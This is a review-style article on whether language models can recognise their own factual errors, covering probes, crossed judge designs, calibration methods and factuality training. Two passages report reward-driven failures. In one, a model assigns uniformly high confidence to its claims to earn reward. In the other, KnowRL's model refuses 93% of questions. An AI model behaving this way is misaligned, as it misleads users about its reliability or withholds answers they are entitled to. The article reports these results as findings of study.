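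Researchers need to run the same judge on the same claims with and without evidence to learn what a model knows about its own errors. If the judge catches an error only when it has the evidence, its success reflects its reading rather than what it had stored. The two results can also be the same. Xie and colleagues found that GPT-4o caught about 55% of FELM's world-knowledge errors with or without search.

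#### News stories

A model can't have learned about an event that happened after its training ended. In *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, Yao, Sun and Xue (2025) had GPT-4o and GLM, a Chinese model, write 92 news stories and then judge them. Every prompt contained something false. One asked for a report on Aryna Sabalenka winning the Australian Open final on 20 January 2024, a week before the match took place. Another said Kobe Bryant, who died in 2020, was rejoining the Los Angeles Lakers.

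When the researchers asked whether whole stories were accurate, GPT-4o called 36 of its own 47 stories false, though it gave a wrong reason for five of them. It accepted nine and gave no verdict on two. GLM rejected 33 of its own 45 stories and accepted ten. Every story contained an error, so a judge that always answered "false" would have been right every time, and these figures don't show whether the models can tell accurate stories from false ones. The errors also came from the prompts. GPT-4o may well have known that Bryant was dead when it wrote the story, which would make that error easier to catch later than a mistake of its own.

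The researchers also split the stories by hand into 1,337 claims, some true and some false. Both models did better on national and international news than on local news. For example, they were more likely to be right about the date of the opening ceremony of the Paris Olympics than about the venue of a free rave in Watertown, Massachusetts. They also did better on lasting facts, such as Massachusetts bordering New Hampshire, than on events. They were better at confirming true claims than at rejecting false ones. Yao and colleagues suspect that the models' training data covers national news and lasting facts more fully.

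Part of the gap between local and national news may come from models declining to judge claims. The researchers counted this as an error, and GLM gave no verdict on about a fifth of the claims. But if a model has no information about a rave in Watertown, declining to judge is the right response.

GPT-4 gave a verdict on many more of the claims from GPT-4o's stories when it had Google search results, and both its right and its wrong verdicts increased. Some of the search results were irrelevant or of poor quality. Even when the search found nothing, GPT-4 tended to give a verdict instead of declining. This can be reasonable for a major event, because a real volcanic eruption in Massachusetts would be widely reported online, but an empty search shows very little about whether a small local event happened.

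### Current models

None of these tests included the strongest models available in late 2026, so they don't show what share of its own false claims such a model would catch. It could do better or worse than the 2023 scores suggest. Newer models know more and often reason before they answer, and reasoning first helped GPT-4 find errors. But newer models also make fewer errors, and those that remain may be the hardest for a model to recognise.

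Other recent results cover only parts of the question. Davidson and colleagues tested GPT 5.4 on basketball scores, but the experimenters, not the model, supplied the wrong scores. Meyer and colleagues asked DeepSeek Flash about its own trivia answers. Its estimates had an AUROC of 0.92, far above the 0.58 to 0.69 for stated confidence in the comparison of five models, but the answers were short and only about nine were wrong.

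Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked nine reports by model developers and found no calibration results in any of them. *The FACTS Leaderboard* ranks models by the accuracy of their answers, which can improve without a model getting any better at finding its remaining errors.

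## Does a model know more about its own errors than it says, or than another model can tell?

FELM can't settle whether models find their own errors harder to detect, as Chen and colleagues suggest, because GPT-4 was not only judging another model's answers but was also a stronger model than ChatGPT, which wrote them. Vicuna-33B hadn't written the answers either, and its verdicts were barely better than chance, so judging another model's work was clearly not enough to find the errors. FELM also contains no answers by GPT-4 or Vicuna, so it can't show how well ChatGPT would have judged theirs.

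### Every model judges every model's answers

A crossed design, in which each model judges every model's answers to the same questions, separates authorship from ability. Some answers have to be right and some wrong, unlike the news stories that Yao and colleagues had two models write and judge, which all contained errors. With two models, A and B, the effect of authorship is:

self-advantage = ½ × (A's score on A + B's score on B − A's score on B − B's score on A)

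Suppose model A scores 80% at judging its own answers and 85% at judging B's, while model B scores 60% on A's answers and 65% on its own. A is 20 points better than B at judging either model's answers, and both models score 5 points higher on B's answers, so the self-advantage is zero. Someone who saw only the scores on B's answers, 85% and 65%, might wrongly conclude that B is particularly bad at judging its own work.

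*Generalized Correctness Models* includes a grid of this kind for five small open models, without any special training. The scores are AUROCs, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The diagonal from top left to bottom right shows each model's score on its own answers.

| Author of the answers | Judge: Mistral 7B | Judge: Qwen2.5 7B | Judge: Llama 3.1 8B | Judge: Qwen3 8B | Judge: Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
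| Mistral 7B | 0.633 | 0.758 | 0.742 | 0.844 | 0.736 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.553 | 0.695 | 0.720 | 0.823 | 0.693 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.532 | 0.679 | 0.717 | 0.819 | 0.678 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.506 | 0.710 | 0.716 | 0.794 | 0.633 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.520 | 0.727 | 0.677 | 0.822 | 0.587 |

The models averaged 0.685 when judging their own answers (the diagonal) and 0.694 when judging other models' answers, so they were about 0.01 worse at judging their own. The comparison is fair because each group gives all five models equal weight, both as authors and as judges. For comparison, GPT-4's lead over ChatGPT in FELM was 0.12 on the same scale. Which model was judging mattered much more than whether it had written the answers, since Qwen3 was the best judge of all five models' answers.

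The individual models don't show a consistent pattern either. Gemma did worse on its own answers than on any other model's, and Mistral did better on its own. The paper's main experiments use MMLU, which includes mathematics as well as factual topics, and they give each answer a single verdict. The grid is therefore better evidence about judging in general than about judging separate claims about the world.

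The researchers also trained two much larger models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B, to predict whether their own and each other's answers were right. When they could read the answers, Qwen was better at judging both models. Its AUROC was 0.838 on its own answers and 0.875 on Llama's, while Llama scored 0.784 on Qwen's answers and 0.788 on its own. Qwen answered more MMLU questions correctly, so it could more often recognise a wrong answer.

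To remove this advantage, the researchers hid the answers and asked each judge to predict success from the question alone. Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. These accuracies aren't very informative, because Llama answered 78.3% of the questions correctly and a judge that always predicted success would have done about as well. The self-advantage in AUROC, by the formula above, was about +0.01 without the answers and −0.02 with them, and chance could easily produce differences that small.

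If it hardly matters which model wrote an answer, one model should be able to learn to judge many. The researchers trained a Qwen3 8B model on graded answers from eight models, including Qwen3 8B itself. The trained model judged Qwen3 8B's answers with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.835 for a copy trained only on Qwen3 8B's answers. It also judged Llama 3 70B's answers far better than Llama's own P(True) did, at 0.849 compared with 0.584. Such a judge partly learns each model's track record. In a version that saw only the question and the chosen option, removing the name of the model that answered lowered accuracy from 78.9% to 76.3%. Anyone who has graded a model's past answers knows its track record, without needing access to its internal workings.

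### Reading a model's activations

The judges described so far expressed their view in words or through the probability of a word, and either could leave out something the model has computed. As a model reads a text, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. A probe is a small classifier that looks for patterns in these numbers. To build one, researchers run the model on labelled claims, save the activations from one layer and fit a weight to each number:

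probability that the claim is true = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b)

Here h₁, h₂ and so on are the activations, w₁, w₂ and b are the fitted weights, and σ converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. The model itself doesn't change. The researchers then test the probe on new claims.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information related to truth, but not that the model uses it. Comparing the probe with the model's own verdict is also slightly unfair, because the probe was trained on labelled examples and the model may not have been.

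#### Two models that succeed on the same questions

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, used probes to test whether a model has information about its own correctness that other models lack. They tested Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on three sets of factual questions and two sets of maths problems. For example, they trained one probe to predict when Gemma would be right from Gemma's own activations, and others to predict it from the activations of Qwen and Llama as they read the same questions. The probes read the activations at the end of the question, before the model answered, so strictly this tests whether a model can tell in advance that it will be right, not whether it can judge a finished claim.

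On the full test sets, a model's own activations had no consistent advantage, which agrees with *Generalized Correctness Models*. Ashuach and colleagues argue that agreement between the models could hide a real advantage. Any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions. A probe that could tell from Llama's activations exactly when Llama would succeed would therefore also predict Gemma's success correctly about 80% of the time, with no information about Gemma. It would be wrong about Gemma on the other 20%, where the two models differed.

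They therefore trained the probes on all the questions but scored them only on those where one model was right and the other wrong. A model's own activations now gave better predictions than outside probes on all three factual datasets, for all three models. The researchers put the advantage at about 5%. The raw differences in AUROC were only about 0.02 or 0.03, so the 5% appears to be the share of the gap between the best outside probe and a perfect score that the model's own probe closed. On the maths problems, outside probes did as well or better.

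These percentages can overstate how useful the ability is. In a second analysis, which added the larger Qwen3 32B, the published figures imply that on factual questions where models disagreed, the three smaller models' own probes had AUROCs of only about 0.50 to 0.57, little better than guessing. Those scores are averages over layers, and the best single layers reached up to about 0.59. By comparison, Gemma's own probe scored about 0.75 on the full TriviaQA set.

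The selection of questions also puts the outside probes at a disadvantage. If a probe has learned to predict Gemma's success from signs of Llama's, those signs mislead it on every question where the two models disagree. The gap therefore reflects both the information Gemma's activations add and the errors Llama's cause. But the same selection produced no self-advantage in maths, so it can't easily explain the whole result.

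A difference between facts and maths is plausible because whether a model remembers who played a character in a film depends on what it learned in training, while another model can often tell that a maths problem is hard. The results by layer also fit this explanation. On factual questions, the advantage was near zero in the early layers and began to grow at around the tenth to fifteenth layer, where the model may be retrieving facts from memory.

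When the researchers reduced the questions to their names and nouns, the probes kept 54% to 75% of their improvement over chance on the three factual datasets. A probe may therefore learn mainly that a model tends to be right about familiar subjects.

The main models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters. Qwen3 32B showed the same advantage on TriviaQA and HotpotQA but none on the third factual dataset, Mintaka. The two papers are compatible, because a signal can exist and still be too weak to affect the choice of judge. A company would probably catch more of its chatbot's errors by using a stronger judge than by having the chatbot judge itself.

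### Checking claims without looking anything up

*Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, March 2026) compares probes with a model's stated verdicts and word probabilities. It tests 18 methods with three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Phi-4-mini). The model acting as judge received only a claim, without the question, the rest of the answer or any documents.

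The nine datasets contain 52,668 claims. Two datasets come from Llama 3.1 8B's own answers. One uses questions from PopQA, which covers famous and obscure subjects, and the other covers subjects that mostly have no Wikipedia page. Other claims come from GPT-3 and an older Mistral model, from simple templates such as "The city of Zürich is in Switzerland", and from people. One of the human datasets, X-Fact, covers 25 languages. Removing claims that a reader couldn't understand without context left 921 of the 2,057 claims from the Mistral model.

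The simplest word-probability method multiplies the probabilities the model gives to each word of a claim. False claims tend to score lower, but so do true claims with rare names or unusual wording. For the stated verdict, the prompt included ten worked examples, and the model wrote a short explanation and then "TRUE" or "FALSE".

The researchers' own probe, INTRA, works in four steps:

1. In each layer, take a weighted average of the activations of all the claim's tokens, using learned weights.
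2. Fit a probe to that average to estimate the probability that the claim is true.
3. Put the estimates from different layers on a common scale.
4. Combine the estimates from the middle third of the layers into one score.

Over all nine datasets and three models, INTRA had an average AUROC of 0.73, the stated verdict 0.72 and the simple word-probability method about 0.69. Vazhentsev and colleagues conclude that methods using internal signals often do better than those using word probabilities. But they trained INTRA on PopQA claims, so the average mixes one familiar kind of claim with eight unfamiliar ones. Their detailed results allow us to separate them:

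| Method | PopQA claims | Average of the other eight datasets |
|---|---|---|
| INTRA | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Stated verdict | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Word probabilities | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Stated verdict with search results | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4.1, without search | 0.85 | 0.84 |

INTRA's lead over the model's stated verdict comes entirely from PopQA. On other kinds of claims, asking the model worked slightly better on average, even though the measure rewards finer scores than a plain "TRUE" or "FALSE". INTRA still beat word probabilities on these claims. So a probe can reveal more than the model's verdict does, but mainly on the kind of claim it was trained for.

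On the eight unfamiliar datasets, Llama's probe still scored higher than Llama's verdicts, 0.76 to 0.75, but the verdicts of Ministral and Phi-4-mini scored higher than their probes. On Llama's own PopQA claims, the probe on Llama's activations scored 0.89, compared with 0.87 for the probe on Ministral's and 0.84 for the probe on Phi-4-mini's, so the other models' activations predicted Llama's errors almost as well as Llama's own did.

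Llama's stated verdicts on its own PopQA claims had an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.64 for Ministral's verdicts on the same claims and 0.63 for Phi-4-mini's. If a model found its own errors hardest to catch, we would expect Llama to have scored lowest. However, Llama also judged the older Mistral model's claims best, and Ministral and Phi-4-mini wrote none of the claims. The study therefore can't show, any more than FELM can, whether Llama did better because it wrote the claims or because it is a better judge.

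The probes worked best on the middle layers. On average over the nine datasets, INTRA scored 0.78 with layers 11 to 22 of Llama, 0.65 with the first layers and 0.68 with the last. It was also faster than asking the model for a verdict, taking 0.06 seconds per claim on Ministral compared with 0.25. When asked for verdicts in languages other than English, the models refused or gave a similar non-answer in up to 58% of cases.

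### Two probabilities for the same claim

Word probabilities can be more useful if the unusual wording of a claim affects both sides of a comparison. Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, a paper from October 2026, measured how likely a model finds the same claim after a prompt that introduces a factual statement and after one that introduces a false statement:

evidence = log P(claim | factual) − log P(claim | not factual)

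confidence = σ(evidence + log-odds that a claim is true before reading it)

They divided the evidence by the number of tokens and averaged it over five pairs of prompts. A rare name makes the claim less likely under both prompts, so its effect largely cancels out. Suppose the average log probability per token is −2.0 after the factual prompt and −2.3 after the other. The evidence is the difference, 0.3. If true and false claims are equally common, the confidence is σ(0.3), or 57%.

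In FELM's world-knowledge part, 72.4% of the segments are correct. The log-odds before reading a segment are therefore ln(0.724 ÷ 0.276), or 0.96, and the same evidence would give a confidence of 78%. When Srey and colleagues set this starting value by assuming equal numbers of true and false claims, but varied the real mix, the calibration error rose from about 0.1 to 0.4 for the most uneven mixes. Supplying the correct proportion reduced the error to as little as 0.04 without changing the claims' ranking.

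The researchers tested 24 models with up to 14 billion parameters on 48,680 true and false statements in eight languages. The new method had the lowest average calibration error, 0.115, and an AUROC of 0.689. Using either of the two probabilities alone gave an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.63. But a version of P(True) that compares the probabilities of "true" and "false" ranked the claims about as well as the new method, with an AUROC of 0.694.

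The new method did worse than its average in languages with less training data. Its AUROC was 0.581 in Hindi and 0.601 in Thai, compared with 0.778 in English. Its calibration error was still lowest in Hindi and Thai, at about 0.06, because its scores there were close to 50% and about half the statements were true. All the other methods were also weak in these two languages.

The statements were translations of one another, so the models had information in English that the method couldn't recover in Hindi. The researchers trained Qwen3.5 4B to give Hindi statements the same evidence scores as their English versions, without telling it which were true. Its AUROC in Hindi rose from 0.570 to 0.705, closing 44% of the gap to English.

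Training models to chat also weakened the signal. The average AUROC fell from 0.736 for base models to 0.652 for chat versions that saw the statements in a chat format, although calibration improved.

### Does a probe read truth or the model's opinion?

A probe trained to separate correct answers from wrong ones may learn something that usually goes with correctness. One candidate is whether the model would endorse the answer. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, tests this by sorting answers into four cells:

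| | Model endorses the answer | Model rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct | A | B |
| Answer is wrong | C | D |

For example, if a model calculates 14 × 14 as 197 and then says that this is correct, the answer belongs in cell C. Correctness and the model's verdict agree in cells A and D, so those cells can't show which of the two a probe has learned. They conflict in cells B and C, so a probe that reads correctness should score B above C, and a probe that reads the verdict should do the opposite.

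Lu had four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answer maths problems and questions about which actor played a character in a film. Each model answered every question eight times. Lu kept the questions with at least one right and one wrong answer, chose one right and one wrong answer to each, and asked the model in a separate turn whether each answer was correct. Lu kept only the pairs for which the model gave both verdicts with at least 70% confidence.

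The film questions also directly test how well a model judges its own answers about facts in the world. Each question has one right and one wrong answer from the same model, so the judge can't succeed just by noticing which questions are hard. The percentages below are calculated from the number of answers in each cell.

| Model | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Balanced accuracy |
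|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 769 of 912 (84%) | 542 of 912 (59%) | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 927 of 2,780 (33%) | 2,487 of 2,780 (89%) | 61% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 470 of 1,660 (28%) | 1,510 of 1,660 (91%) | 60% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 375 of 508 (74%) | 392 of 508 (77%) | 75% |

All four models did better than chance. But Llama and the larger Qwen model caught a high share of their errors mainly because they rejected most of their answers, including about two-thirds or more of the correct ones.

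Lu's simplest probe uses the model's activations at the last token of each answer, before the model gives its verdict. Lu subtracted the average for wrong answers from the average for correct ones, without using the verdicts. This gives a direction in activation space, and an answer scores higher the further it lies in that direction. Lu then tested the direction built from maths answers on film answers, and vice versa. For all four models, the probe tended to rank wrong answers that the model endorsed above correct answers that it rejected, with AUROCs from 0.567 to 0.874.

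Lu next tried to separate the two signals. Let A, B, C and D stand for the average activations in the four cells:

verdict direction = ½(A + C) − ½(B + D)

correctness direction = ½(A + B) − ½(C + D)

The verdict direction carried over from one subject to the other in all eight tests, predicting the verdict with AUROCs from 0.572 to 0.928. The correctness direction predicted correctness worse than chance, with AUROCs from 0.167 to 0.441. In cells B and C, every correct answer is one the model rejected, so an AUROC of 0.167 for correctness is the same as 0.833 for the verdict. The correctness direction therefore tended to follow the model's verdict, even though it was built to isolate correctness.

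This is surprising because the correctness direction gives endorsed and rejected answers equal weight. One possible explanation is that a yes-or-no verdict is a crude measure of confidence. A model may be more confident in correct answers than in incorrect ones, both among those it endorses and among those it rejects. The correctness direction would then still partly reflect confidence, which is higher in cell C than in cell B. Lu ruled out some simpler explanations, such as answer length and the probability of the answer's words.

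The result makes a probe's success on several subjects weaker evidence that it detects truth. The part of the signal that carries over between subjects may be the model's opinion, and a probe that detects opinion would miss the errors that the model endorses. If GPT-4's activations behave in the same way, such a probe would probably have accepted the false claim about Willis Smith's education. The advantage that Ashuach and colleagues found could also come from a model's confidence, which is specific to that model and is often, but not always, higher when the model is right.

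Lu's cases are not typical, since they come from questions that a model answered both correctly and incorrectly and include only confident verdicts. The test covers only directions based on averages, so it doesn't show that a more complex probe such as INTRA would fail in the same way, although INTRA's results outside PopQA suggest that this is worth testing.

### Acting on confidence

A model can also act on internal information that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, an interim report on eleven models, tests this with the Delegate Game. The model either answers each question itself or passes it to a teammate, aiming for as many correct team answers as possible. It has already seen how often the teammate is right. The researchers know from an earlier test which questions the model can answer, so they can check whether it passes the ones it can't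 answer to the teammate, without asking how confident it is.

Eight of the eleven models improved their accuracy in the game on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions that require reasoning. Only two did so on SimpleQA, which asks for short factual answers. Some models passed on too many factual questions, and others gave wrong answers in the game to questions they had previously answered correctly. Several did better when the researchers made the factual questions multiple-choice.

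A second measure, the correlation between a model's choice to answer a question and whether it had answered it correctly before, shows more ability than these results suggest. A score of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means a perfect choice every time. Most models scored above zero on factual questions as well, but the highest score on any set was 0.32. If a model could answer half the questions and passed on half, that score would mean it chose to answer 66% of the questions it could answer and passed on 66% of those it couldn't. Some of the correlation may come from visible clues, such as the length of the question, which another model could use too.

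The report also tests whether models can anticipate their own answers. In the Second Chance Game, the researchers repeat a multiple-choice question and tell the model that its previous answer was wrong, without showing it that answer. To succeed, the model has to work out what it would have chosen and pick something else. Several models changed their answers more often than when the researchers said only that the previous answer had been lost. But Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3 also chose more randomly, so they may have changed their answers without knowing what they had said before.

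## Can a model be trained to judge its own claims better?

Training can improve a model's judgment of its own claims, but training that makes its answers more accurate doesn't by itself improve that judgment. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, trained seven open models on the answers to trivia questions and tested them on other trivia questions. Before each answer, they asked the model whether it could answer correctly. Accuracy rose in all seven models, by 2 to 12 percentage points. But the AUROC of these judgments fell in six of them, which means those models became worse at separating the questions they would get right from the ones they would get wrong.

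The researchers then went back to the original models and trained only their judgment, using each model's own right and wrong answers as labels. The table gives accuracy and AUROC for four of the seven models.

| Model | Original | Trained on answers | Trained on judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 39%, 0.739 | 51%, 0.519 | 42%, 0.777 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53%, 0.724 | 60%, 0.682 | 55%, 0.812 |
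| Qwen2.5 32B | 68%, 0.819 | 72%, 0.793 | 68%, 0.829 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74%, 0.672 | 76%, 0.634 | 75%, 0.717 |

Judgment training raised the AUROC of all seven models. It lowered the smallest model's accuracy by 14 points and changed the accuracy of the others by at most 3 points. But in a separate test, the judgments of two older Llama 2 models stayed at chance after the same kind of training. Those two models were judging whether they could answer a question, so the result is only indirect evidence about judging a finished claim.

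### Training on the model's own verdicts

An earlier method has the model judge finished claims and then learn from its own verdicts. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Alignment for Factuality*, applied it to two of Meta's models with 7 billion parameters:

1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt.
2. GPT-3.5 splits each answer into claims and turns each claim into a question.
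3. The model gives its P(True) for each claim, and the average becomes the answer's score.
4. The model trains on pairs of answers, so that it becomes more likely to write the kind that scored higher.

The models were overconfident in step 3, so the researchers added a tuning step before it. They had the model answer about 82,000 questions several times each, compared its answers with an answer key, and trained it to say "true" to the right ones and "false" to the wrong ones. This raised Llama 2 7B's average AUROC on five multiple-choice tests from 0.63 to 0.69. The model's judgment did improve, but the test makers, not the model, wrote the wrong options. The best version of the method also relies on more than the model's own opinion, because the model learned to judge from an answer key.

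The next table shows what happened to Llama 2 7B's biographies.

| Version | True facts per biography | False facts per biography | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.84 | 12.65 | 40.5% |
| Trained on untuned verdicts | 8.46 | 11.17 | 42.7% |
| Trained on tuned verdicts | 12.12 | 14.44 | 46.5% |

With tuned verdicts, the model wrote more true facts but also more false ones. For the older LLaMA 7B, true facts rose from 7.70 to 8.54, while false ones fell from 16.92 to 13.49.

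The danger in step 4 is that if the model gives a false claim a high P(True), the training rewards answers that contain the claim. This is most likely to happen with popular misconceptions. On TruthfulQA, the untuned verdicts had an AUROC of 0.51, barely better than guessing. When Llama 2 was trained on those verdicts, its share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA fell from 50.4% to 44.5%. With tuned verdicts, it rose to 55.1%.

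The fall may have happened because the model reinforced its own errors, or because it avoided fewer questions and so had more chances to be wrong. It gave informative answers 95% of the time, up from 88%. LLaMA 7B became more truthful even with untuned verdicts, so they don't always do harm.

### Attaching a confidence to each claim

In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) train a model to state its confidence in every claim as it writes an answer, a method they call CURE. In one example they wrote for the model to imitate, about the 1886 Haymarket riot in Chicago, the claim that police killed two demonstrators the day before the riot is given a confidence of 0.4, while the vaguer claim that police killed several is given 0.95.

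The training of their main model, Llama 3.1 8B, has three stages.

1. **Format.** The model learns to list its claims with a confidence for each. VeriScore checks the claims in the training examples against web pages, and a larger Llama model rewrites the confidences to match: above 0.8 for a supported claim, about 0.5 for an inconclusive one and near 0 for an unsupported one. Reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to write answers that earn a high reward, then favours claims that are relevant and possible to check.
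2. **Confidence.** The model writes four answers to each prompt. The researchers take the one with the worst Brier score and have the larger model correct its confidences without changing the claims. The model then trains to prefer the corrected version. Since both versions contain the same claims, it can only learn about confidence.
3. **Factuality.** Reinforcement learning now rewards true claims. The researchers exclude the words and numbers that express confidence from this stage, so that it doesn't undo the second one.

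The reward in the third stage is:

reward = true claims − 0.6 × all claims

A true claim adds 0.4 to the score and a false one subtracts 0.6, so writing a claim raises the expected score only if the claim is more than 60% likely to be true. When the model answers a user, it leaves out every claim with a confidence below 0.8 and shows the confidence beside each of the others.

Liu and Wang tested the model on real users' prompts from FactBench, on biographies, and on LongFact's questions, which need long answers. They used VeriScore to produce the labels.

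| Version | FactBench AUROC | LongFact accuracy | LongFact AUROC | Biography accuracy | Biography AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.541 | 74.5% | 0.591 | 45.7% | 0.691 |
| After stage 1 | 0.605 | 83.7% | 0.598 | 49.2% | 0.618 |
| After stage 2 | 0.648 | 89.8% | 0.656 | 64.7% | 0.688 |
| After stage 3 | 0.667 | 90.2% | 0.669 | 65.9% | 0.676 |

On FactBench, accuracy rose from 78.1% after the first stage to 84.4% after the third. Judgment improved on FactBench and LongFact but not on biographies, where the AUROC ended slightly below the original model's and the calibration error rose from 0.124 to 0.189. Liu and Wang suggest that the original model looked well calibrated on biographies because it gave uniformly low confidence to claims that were often false. That could explain its low calibration error but not its AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. The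 comparison is imperfect because the original model's confidence came from its word probabilities and because each version judged the claims in its own answers.

Biography accuracy rose from 49.2% to 64.7% in the second stage, which is odd because that stage trains only the confidences. Liu and Wang think learning accurate confidence also helps a model write accurate claims. A simpler possible explanation is the 0.8 cut-off. If the accuracy figures count only the claims that pass it, better confidences would raise accuracy even if the model wrote the same claims as before.

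The best evidence that judgment needs its own training is a version that rewarded truth and good confidence together. On FactBench it was nearly as accurate as CURE (83.9% compared with 84.4%), but its AUROC was only 0.620, and about 95% of its confidence scores were above 0.9. As more of its claims became true, the model could earn most of the reward by giving every claim high confidence.

CURE also improved the judgment of a second model, Qwen3 4B, on all three tests. The model's AUROC rose from 0.51–0.54 to 0.63–0.67, although only 24.6% of the claims in its biographies were true.

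### How many true claims survive?

A model can raise its accuracy by leaving out whatever it is unsure of, including things that are true. Liu and Wang report that CURE's recall stayed competitive with the original model's, and that a higher cut-off trades recall for accuracy. With a penalty of 1 instead of 0.6 in the reward, a true claim would earn nothing and a false one would lose a full point, and in their tests the model became too cautious.

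*Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports precision and recall separately for a related method, calibration-aware generation. Models trained this way label each step of their reasoning as reliable or unreliable and then answer from the reliable steps. To make the training examples, the researchers check each step with VeriScore and use GPT-5 to remove or soften the parts of the answer that came from unreliable steps. The labels are rough, because a step counts as reliable if a large enough share of its claims has support. A threshold of 0.4 to 0.5 worked best, and at 0.4 a "reliable" step could contain two supported claims and three unsupported ones.

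The table shows averages over five sets of prompts, before and after this training.

| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 55.1% → 64.1% | 75.0% → 68.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 60.2% → 70.8% | 79.4% → 73.1% |
| Qwen3 14B | 62.7% → 72.5% | 79.9% → 78.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 56.4% → 65.3% | 63.2% → 69.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.9% → 70.4% | 67.7% → 79.0% |

Precision rose for all five models, but recall fell for the Qwen models and rose for the Llama models. A further step, training a smaller model on a larger one's predictions, brought Qwen3 8B's recall back up to 76.8% and lowered its precision by only about a point.

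However, recall here doesn't count every true claim that disappears:

recall = true claims ÷ K, but never more than 1

K is the median number of true claims in all the models' answers to that kind of prompt. If K is 20, an answer that shrinks from 40 true claims to 20 still has a recall of 100%. The Qwen models' final answers became 56% to 63% shorter. Some of the missing text must have been false or padding, but we can't tell from the recall figures how many true claims were also removed.

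Luo and colleagues also tested the labels themselves. On biographies and one other set of prompts, the labels matched the fact-checks better than the verdicts of an untrained model of the same size did. Changing the labels also changed the length of the answers, which grew longer when the researchers relabelled unreliable steps as reliable and shorter when they did the reverse.

Part of the improvement, though, came from imitating GPT-5's shorter answers. Qwen3 14B's average score, which combines precision and recall, was 67.5 before training. Training on the rewritten answers without labels raised it to 69.7, and adding the labels raised it to 73.1.

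### Errors that survive the training

Fu and colleagues also designed a way to keep a model's judgment up to date as it learns new facts. They first correct only the wrong parts of the model's own answers, saving several versions of the model as they go. They then train a separate set of weights to judge what each saved version can answer. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to reward the model for answering when it can and for explaining why it can't when it doesn't know the answer.

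On new trivia questions, this method raised Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy from 67.2% to 69.2% and its AUROC from 0.688 to 0.809. Ordinary training on the same facts lowered accuracy to 54.6% and AUROC to 0.519. An existing method, EliCal, reached an AUROC of 0.810 on the original model, although with lower accuracy, so the new method's advantage is mainly in keeping up as the model learns new facts. Over three rounds of new facts, AUROC fell from 0.798 to 0.754 when the model's judgment was trained only once, but stayed near 0.80 when it was retrained each round.

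Even after all this training, the model classified 43% of the questions it got wrong as ones it could answer, down from 68%. Repeated errors were still the hardest for it to recognise. Across 1,149 questions that the model answered wrongly in all 16 attempts, the confidence of its trained judgment averaged 0.41 when the wrong answers varied widely and 0.81 when more than four-fifths of the attempts gave the same wrong answer, though only 31 questions were of the latter kind. Placing a false but related sentence before a question also raised average confidence, from 0.60 to 0.77, while accuracy fell slightly.

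CURE and calibration-aware generation take their labels from web searches, so training doesn't simply reinforce the model's existing judgments. But the model can also learn VeriScore's mistakes. If VeriScore rejects true claims because they are hard to find online, the model may learn to give such claims low confidence and leave them out.

### Equal conditions

Published gains are hard to compare because each paper uses its own models, prompts and fact-checker. In October 2026, *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* compared five methods (FLAME, FactAlign, KnowRL, FactGRPO and FAITH) using the same starting model, Llama 3.1 8B, and the same four tests. The study didn't include self-alignment, CURE, calibration-aware generation or the method of Fu and colleagues, and it measured how factual the answers were, not how well the models judged them. It is still relevant because the five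 methods use similar rewards and the same fact-checker often scores them.

None of the five made the model significantly more factual overall. The two small exceptions were on biographies, after the researchers removed irrelevant claims: FactGRPO's combined score rose by 0.017, and FAITH had higher precision. But FAITH's biographies were one sentence long and contained 0.4 true claims on average, compared with 12.0 for the untrained model.

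Some gains did replicate in the original set-ups. FactAlign's published model wrote more supported claims per answer than its starting model (32.4 vs. 30.5) and fewer unsupported ones (12.0 vs. 14.7). FLAME's biographies were again more factual than those from standard training, but the paper's claim that its training does not reduce helpfulness did not replicate.

On 500 short questions, KnowRL's published model also reproduced its reported gain in accuracy, which rose from 2.0% to 5.7% of the questions it answered. But refusals rose from 10% to 93% of all questions, and the number of correct answers fell from nine to two. This is unsurprising because a correct answer earns 2 points, a wrong one loses 1 and a refusal earns 1. Refusing therefore has a higher expected reward whenever the model has less than a two-thirds chance of being right.

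FAITH had the opposite problem. It estimates whether the model knows the answer to a question and puts the estimate into the prompt. The estimates were informative, since the model answered questions marked "known" correctly more than twice as often as those marked "unknown". Yet the model almost never declined to answer, even though 17% to 56% of the questions were marked unknown.

The reruns were smaller than the originals. The FactGRPO rerun, for example, used about a tenth of the published training steps, so its lack of improvement doesn't show that the full method fails.

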